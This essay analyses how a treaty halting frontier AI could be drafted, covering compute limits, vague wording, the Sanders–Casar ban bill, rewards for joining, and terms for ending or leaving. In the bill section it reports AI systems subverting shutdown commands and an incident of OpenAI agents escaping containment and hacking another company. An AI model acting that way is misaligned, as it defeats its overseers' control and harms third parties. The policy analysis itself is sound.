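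A limit on training compute may also slow the algorithmic progress that would make it outdated. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, such methods lose some of their value. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be under a halt, and it may be smaller for improvements in data, which seem to help even in small runs.

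Critics also object that any exact limit encourages companies to work just below it, for example by training at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or to put their effort into whatever it does not count. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. The draft partly addresses these problems with a lower limit for post-training and a band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP where inspectors can see what people are trying.

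Some researchers would rather limit what a model has learned than how much compute went into it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers loss better than compute alone because it captures gains in efficiency. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, such as taking no account of reinforcement learning.

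Loss would also be awkward to use as a treaty limit. It depends on the test text, so the parties would need a shared test that neither had trained on. Developers can forecast the loss before a run, but they can't know it exactly until the model exists, whereas the parties can count FLOP in advance. Loss would be more useful as evidence that a FLOP limit needs to change.

The usual way to deal with an ageing limit is to keep the exact number and revise it on fixed dates. The draft partly does this. The technical body can propose new limits at any time, its director-general can impose one for 30 days in an emergency, and all parties meet for a review every three years. Three years is too long. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the limit would by then allow models that would take 27 times as much computing power to train with today's methods. And if the United States and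 China disagree about a revision, the old limit stays in force and continues to weaken.

The parties could reverse this by agreeing that the limit falls every year unless both governments vote to keep it. If it fell by a factor of three each year, it would go from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade the other. But if progress in methods slowed, perhaps because the halt also restricted research, the parties would be banning harmless training. They could reduce this risk by tying each cut to tests of what recent models can do, which the technical body already has the power to run.

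No schedule can lower the limit forever, because smaller runs need fewer chips and small sites are harder to detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the ownership of the other 4.5 million is less certain. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement. This is a reason to register chips early, while the limit is still high enough that breaking it requires a building too large to hide.

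## AI halt terms that guide or come later: purpose, new methods, promises and ending

Compute limits, inspections and the order of steps have to work from the day an AI halt begins. Negotiators have more freedom with terms that no government needs to apply that day, such as the reason for the halt, the rules for methods not yet invented, the rewards for joining and the conditions for ending the halt.

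### Joining for different reasons

In the preamble to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the parties say they are alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". A government might find this far-fetched but still want a halt because it fears that a rival's AI will undermine its nuclear deterrent, or that machines will put millions of its citizens out of work. Scher and colleagues welcome such allies, noting that a halt would also reduce these risks. But such a government might refuse to sign the preamble even if it accepted every article.

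Negotiators could cover all these reasons with a phrase such as "aware of the grave risks of advanced AI". The Security Council did something similar in Resolution 2249 on the Islamic State, which governments with different legal theories could all support. The open phrase would probably cause little trouble in the first years, because a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is the same whether a government fears extinction or unemployment.

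Exemptions would be harder. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can exempt activities that he or she considers safe. Suppose a company wants to train a large model to run warehouse robots. The model may well be safe if the treaty's purpose is to prevent extinction, but if the purpose includes protecting jobs, it may be what some members joined to stop. An interpreter should read "safe" in light of the treaty's purpose, but an open preamble would supply several purposes. Preambles can also matter more than their drafters expect. Nuclear-weapon states still cite the phrase about easing international tension in the NPT's preamble as a reason to delay disarmament.

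The bigger problem comes when the parties have to decide whether the danger has passed. Suppose that after eight years researchers find a reliable way to control superhuman AI. The members then disagree about ending the halt because they joined for different reasons. One that feared extinction wants to end it. One that feared its rival's army objects because it is still behind. One that feared job losses wants a plan for displaced workers first.

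In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how such a halt should end, Finke (2026) points out that a test of whether the risks are under control requires the signatories to agree on why they limited AI, as well as on the limits. A council of experts would not remove this difficulty, because a government may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council.

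Finke says the conditions for relaxing the halt must cover the risks of AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society. This gives every member a stake in the conditions but makes them harder to meet. If three independent conditions each had a 60 percent chance of being met within ten years, the chance of meeting all three in that time would be 22 percent.

Governments can probably leave the preamble ambiguous, as long as they agree elsewhere in the text on a list of risks that must be under control before the halt ends. If they can't agree on that list during negotiations, they are unlikely to find it easier once some of them want to resume AI development.

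### Methods nobody has invented yet

Limiting computing power doesn't stop people from finding better ways to use it. According to a study Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty lets anyone keep twice that much outside a monitored facility. It therefore restricts research too, but it can't list methods that haven't been discovered yet.

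Instead, in Article I the parties promise not to engage in activities that "materially advance toward ASI", short for artificial superintelligence. Article II defines this as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out "the destruction of humanity". Article VIII describes the restricted research. Some of the wording in these articles is general and some is vague:

| Wording in the draft | Kind of wording | Effect |
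|---|---|---|
| Training by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods" | General | Covers learning methods not yet invented |
| Design of "more efficient AI chips" | General | Covers any gain in efficiency, however small |
| Activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence | Vague | Leaves open how much progress is material |
| Methods that "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed | Vague | Leaves open how large a reduction is dramatic |

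The general phrases should age fairly well, as general wording did in Canfil's experiment with lawyers, but the vague ones invite disputes. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to clean training data that cuts the computing power a model needs by 20 percent. Few people would call that dramatic, but ten such improvements, compounding, would cut the computing power needed by almost 90 percent. A government could defend each improvement as minor, while its rival could describe the series as a race toward superintelligence.

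The definition of superintelligence has a different weakness. It is clear enough, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets it. The drafters get around this by having the parties presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission was aiming for superintelligence. The treaty therefore relies mostly on the exact limits, and the definition mainly explains what they are for.

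Some older treaties define a banned thing by its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this, and so does a 1995 protocol banning laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol as a precedent but note that its approach would be too weak for AI. Unlike a blinding laser, a dangerous AI might be created by accident, by a company trying to build a better assistant. The draft therefore has to define research by its likely effects, which are much harder to predict than a laser's.

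The technical body would fill the gaps through a research division with a representative from each party. The division would sort restricted research into "prohibited", which nobody may do, and "controlled", which governments must monitor. Researchers could ask it in advance whether a project is allowed. It could also redraw the boundaries as the field changed, though the United States or China could veto a change. This is a sensible use of deferral, because a named body would give the answers, normally before the work began.

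The drafters use almost no vague wording for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Developers may use only techniques on a list that the technical body maintains, so a new method is forbidden until the body approves it. Similarly, since 1946, American law has restricted information on certain nuclear subjects from the moment someone creates it until officials decide to release it.

But the list doesn't apply to smaller runs. Many of the innovations in the study that Scher cites took only around 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the list takes effect. For this research, which inspectors are least likely to see, the treaty relies mainly on the vague terms "materially advance" and "dramatically reduce".

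The draft also leaves some annexes to be written, which would define an AI chip more precisely and describe how to monitor chip factories and approved training runs. Scher and colleagues point out that NPT members settled the details of nuclear inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The NPT set deadlines for doing so, though many members missed them. The AI draft sets no deadlines for its annexes, but the parties would be under pressure to finish the factory annex because any factory that nobody can track has to stop making AI chips.

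Vague wording is most dangerous where it can justify force. The draft lets a party take protective action, including military strikes, against attempts to develop superintelligence in breach of several articles, among them Article I and the article on research. A government could therefore cite a vague clause as grounds for bombing a data center. Negotiators could keep the broad ban but limit what it triggers. A suspected "material advance" would lead to questions and a ruling by the research division, and only a breach of an exact rule, such as the training limit, could justify anything more.

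### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Broad definitions may also cover software that nobody means to ban. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI, adapted from an American bill to protect whistleblowers, is "possibly too broad" and could include spellcheckers. This does little harm because a spellchecker falls far below their draft's limits on training.

The objection is more serious when the definition determines what is illegal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress, not yet law, that would outlaw superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system that meets either one would be banned. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily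 modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", including by "undermining the U.S. government". Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

In November the libertarian magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalize today's AI. The bill's wording gives this objection some force. The summary doesn't specify whether "human" performance means that of an average person or the best expert. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would restrict, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", so a prosecutor could quote him against Anthropic's existing models. "Undermining" a government is even vaguer, since it could describe a coup or a flood of false news stories.

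Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* reports that, according to the senator's office, the bill would also outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Supporters could reply that this wording is meant to cover some current systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Someone alarmed by that incident would be unlikely to want a definition that excluded those agents.

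Supporters could also argue that the bill creates a federal agency to write clear rules, much as the draft treaty relies on its technical body. That helps only if the rules are written before the criminal penalties apply. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning, and a cautious company might abandon harmless work rather than risk prison. *Reason* reported that Casar was by then calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would spare most ordinary uses, but it would also have to distinguish an AI that improves its successor from one that helps a programmer fix mistakes.

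Courts could settle the meaning of an American law this broad, but if two rival governments agreed on such a ban, each could accuse the other's leading companies of violating it at any time. Both would probably ignore the clause until they came into conflict over something else. A treaty therefore needs a narrower definition than a domestic law does, or an agreed list of exempt systems.

### Promises to states that give something up

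Most countries have no leading AI company. By joining a halt, they would give up the chance to build one, accept inspections, and have little say in how the agreement works. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can amend the treaty between themselves. Other members may recommend changes, but the Executive Council "is not obligated to adopt them".

In return, the preamble refers to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, but no article obliges anyone to provide anything. The firmest reward is that members may buy AI chips from one another with a "presumption of approval", while sales to outsiders are presumed to be forbidden. Sales of chipmaking equipment get no presumption of approval, and each one needs American and Chinese consent. The Council may also cap the world's yearly chip production.

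There is a case for keeping the promise of benefits vague. Nobody knows which uses of AI will be valuable in ten years, and negotiating how much each of 190 countries should receive could delay a halt that its supporters consider urgent. Nearly every country joined the NPT despite the vague promise in Article VI.

But Article VI has disappointed the non-nuclear members, who stay mainly because each wants its neighbors to remain without nuclear weapons. An AI halt would create a weaker incentive of this kind. A small country would be safer if the United States and China stopped, but it would get that safety whether or not it joined. Its reason for joining would have to be access to chips, the promised benefits or the threat of punishment.

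A disappointed member could also become more dangerous over time. If training methods keep improving, a country will need fewer chips to build a powerful model. By the tenth year, the United States and China could depend heavily on the cooperation of states that hardly mattered in the first.

Negotiators can therefore leave extra rewards vague, but not the ones that persuade a state to sign. A country that joins for access to computing should be promised something specific, such as a guaranteed share of the monitored chips or the right to use existing models on the same terms as American and Chinese customers. It should also have a date on which it can refuse to continue, as the NPT's non-nuclear members had until 1995.

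### Who decides that the danger has passed

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as the danger does, possibly for decades. Article XV of their draft gives the treaty "unlimited duration", and none of its articles sets conditions for ending it. They suggest some in the accompanying paper. Before the halt ends, researchers might need a record of several years of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and experts might need to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

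Leaving out the conditions for ending the halt makes it easier for governments to sign, since nobody knows what a solution would look like. But the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the limits, so whichever prefers the halt could keep them in place forever by never being satisfied. The other would then have a strong motive to withdraw or cheat.

Older treaties offer little guidance on how to end a halt. Finke examined agreements on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, missile defense, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their drafters mostly wrote rules for states that wanted to leave early. Some treaties set a term, such as 15 years for the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arsenals, and let the members decide whether to extend it.

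Conditions for ending a halt that are easy to check tend to measure the wrong thing. Anyone can tell when five years have passed, but the danger may be greater by then. A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to observe, but under a halt it would mostly show that the old models are safe. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an accident on purpose.

Technical tests can mislead too. Finke describes a trial of defenses meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking the model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a version to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the treaty had required only the 3,000-hour test, governments would have relaxed the limits on the strength of defenses that would soon fail. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would also work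 hard to pass whatever test the treaty named, whether or not their systems were safe.

Finke therefore recommends deferral. The halt would run for five years, during which the parties would set up a new organization to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would take effect only if the parties accepted them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

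The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer but did not restrict the chemicals that damaged it. They added binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. The restrictions would apply at once, and the parties would postpone only the decision on how to end them.

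This uses deferral better than most earlier agreements did, because it names a body, a task and a date. Its weakness is that the agreement ends after five years unless the parties decide otherwise, so a government that wants to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. Developers who expected this would spend the fifth year buying chips and preparing large training runs, as Finke acknowledges. The race after the halt might then be faster than the one before it.

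Under Finke's plan, deadlock favors the state that wants to resume development, while under the draft by Scher and colleagues it favors the state that wants to continue the halt. A compromise would be to make the consequences of deadlock less drastic. If the parties could not agree after five years, the training limit might triple and stay there for two more years, with everything else unchanged. Neither side would get its way by refusing to negotiate, and the parties could argue about the size of the next step instead of everything at once. Tripling the limit could still be too much if methods had improved in the meantime, so the parties would first need to test models trained just below the old limit.

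**"Broad scientific consensus."** In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement with a much shorter condition. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence to last at least until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could keep it safe and under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement among its reasons for stopping construction of new AI data centers.

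The wording suits a petition, whose signers needed to agree only that nobody should build superintelligence yet. In a treaty, it would raise questions that the signers never had to answer. Broad agreement might mean 70 percent of researchers or 95 percent. Company scientists know the systems best but have the most to gain from a favorable verdict. "Strong public buy-in" would be hard to measure in China, where people can't freely campaign against government policy. The statement also sets only a minimum for lifting the ban, so a government could keep the ban without breaking its word even if every scientist agreed.

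Experts who take the danger seriously disagree widely about how long it would take to make AI safe, so a government could find a respected expert to support almost any date. Amodei thinks that "with the right choices" the risks can be very small, and calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

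The Sanders–Casar bill avoids this problem by tying its pause on advanced AI to an institution. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator's office describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent and the pause as temporary, lasting until the new agency is running and has "clear rules" for safe development. Officials could check this condition quite easily, but it doesn't require the rules to work. An administration that disliked the pause could publish weak rules within months to end it.

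**Anthropic's delay.** Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic would require higher standards of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had therefore delayed pre-training "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, without giving a date.

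Someone with access to the company's records could confirm whether the six weeks had passed, but only Anthropic can decide when the filters are good enough. That discretion is reasonable in a company's own policy, since no rival has stopped work in return. In an agreement between two governments, "until the filters improve" would allow either to resume after even a slight improvement.

The minimum delay has the opposite fault, since it can be exact but too short to matter. Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. A treaty could combine the two kinds of term. A minimum period would stop a party from declaring success in the first month, and a named body would then judge whether the open condition had been met.

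### Deferral without interim limits

Diplomats in Geneva chose a riskier form of deferral on November 21, 2026, when they agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They met under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose 128 members decide by consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting, states that more than 100 countries wanted a new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

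They could not get a mandate for one, Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The conference instead asked governments "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to write the rules, after 13 years of discussion.

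The open mandate kept the main producers of these weapons in the talks, and a treaty without them would have left out the armies it was meant to restrain. Governments may also agree more readily to be bound by rules once they can read them. But the decision does not limit the weapons in the meantime. Any country can keep building them while it objects to the draft, so the governments that least want rules lose nothing by waiting. The undecided point also matters most to both sides, and the experts cannot settle it if a country objects.

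If governments started talks on an AI halt this way, companies could train several new generations of models before anyone knew whether the rules would be binding. Negotiators who cannot agree on a full halt would do better to accept a modest binding limit first and leave stricter limits for later. A government that wanted the limit changed would then have a reason to keep negotiating.

### Leaving early

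A state that dislikes the terms for ending a halt could withdraw. Finke would allow this for "extraordinary events", as would Scher and colleagues. The phrase comes from nuclear treaties, and in practice each government judges for itself whether such events have occurred. Few great powers would sign without such an exit. Finke would require four months' notice, about as long as the fastest recent construction of a large AI data center took, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

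Scher and colleagues would require a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that time it would have to hand over its large groups of chips and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. A great power might refuse, but the other members would have months of warning and an unmistakable breach to respond to. A state that complied would gain little from stretching the meaning of "extraordinary events", because it would leave without the means to resume training.
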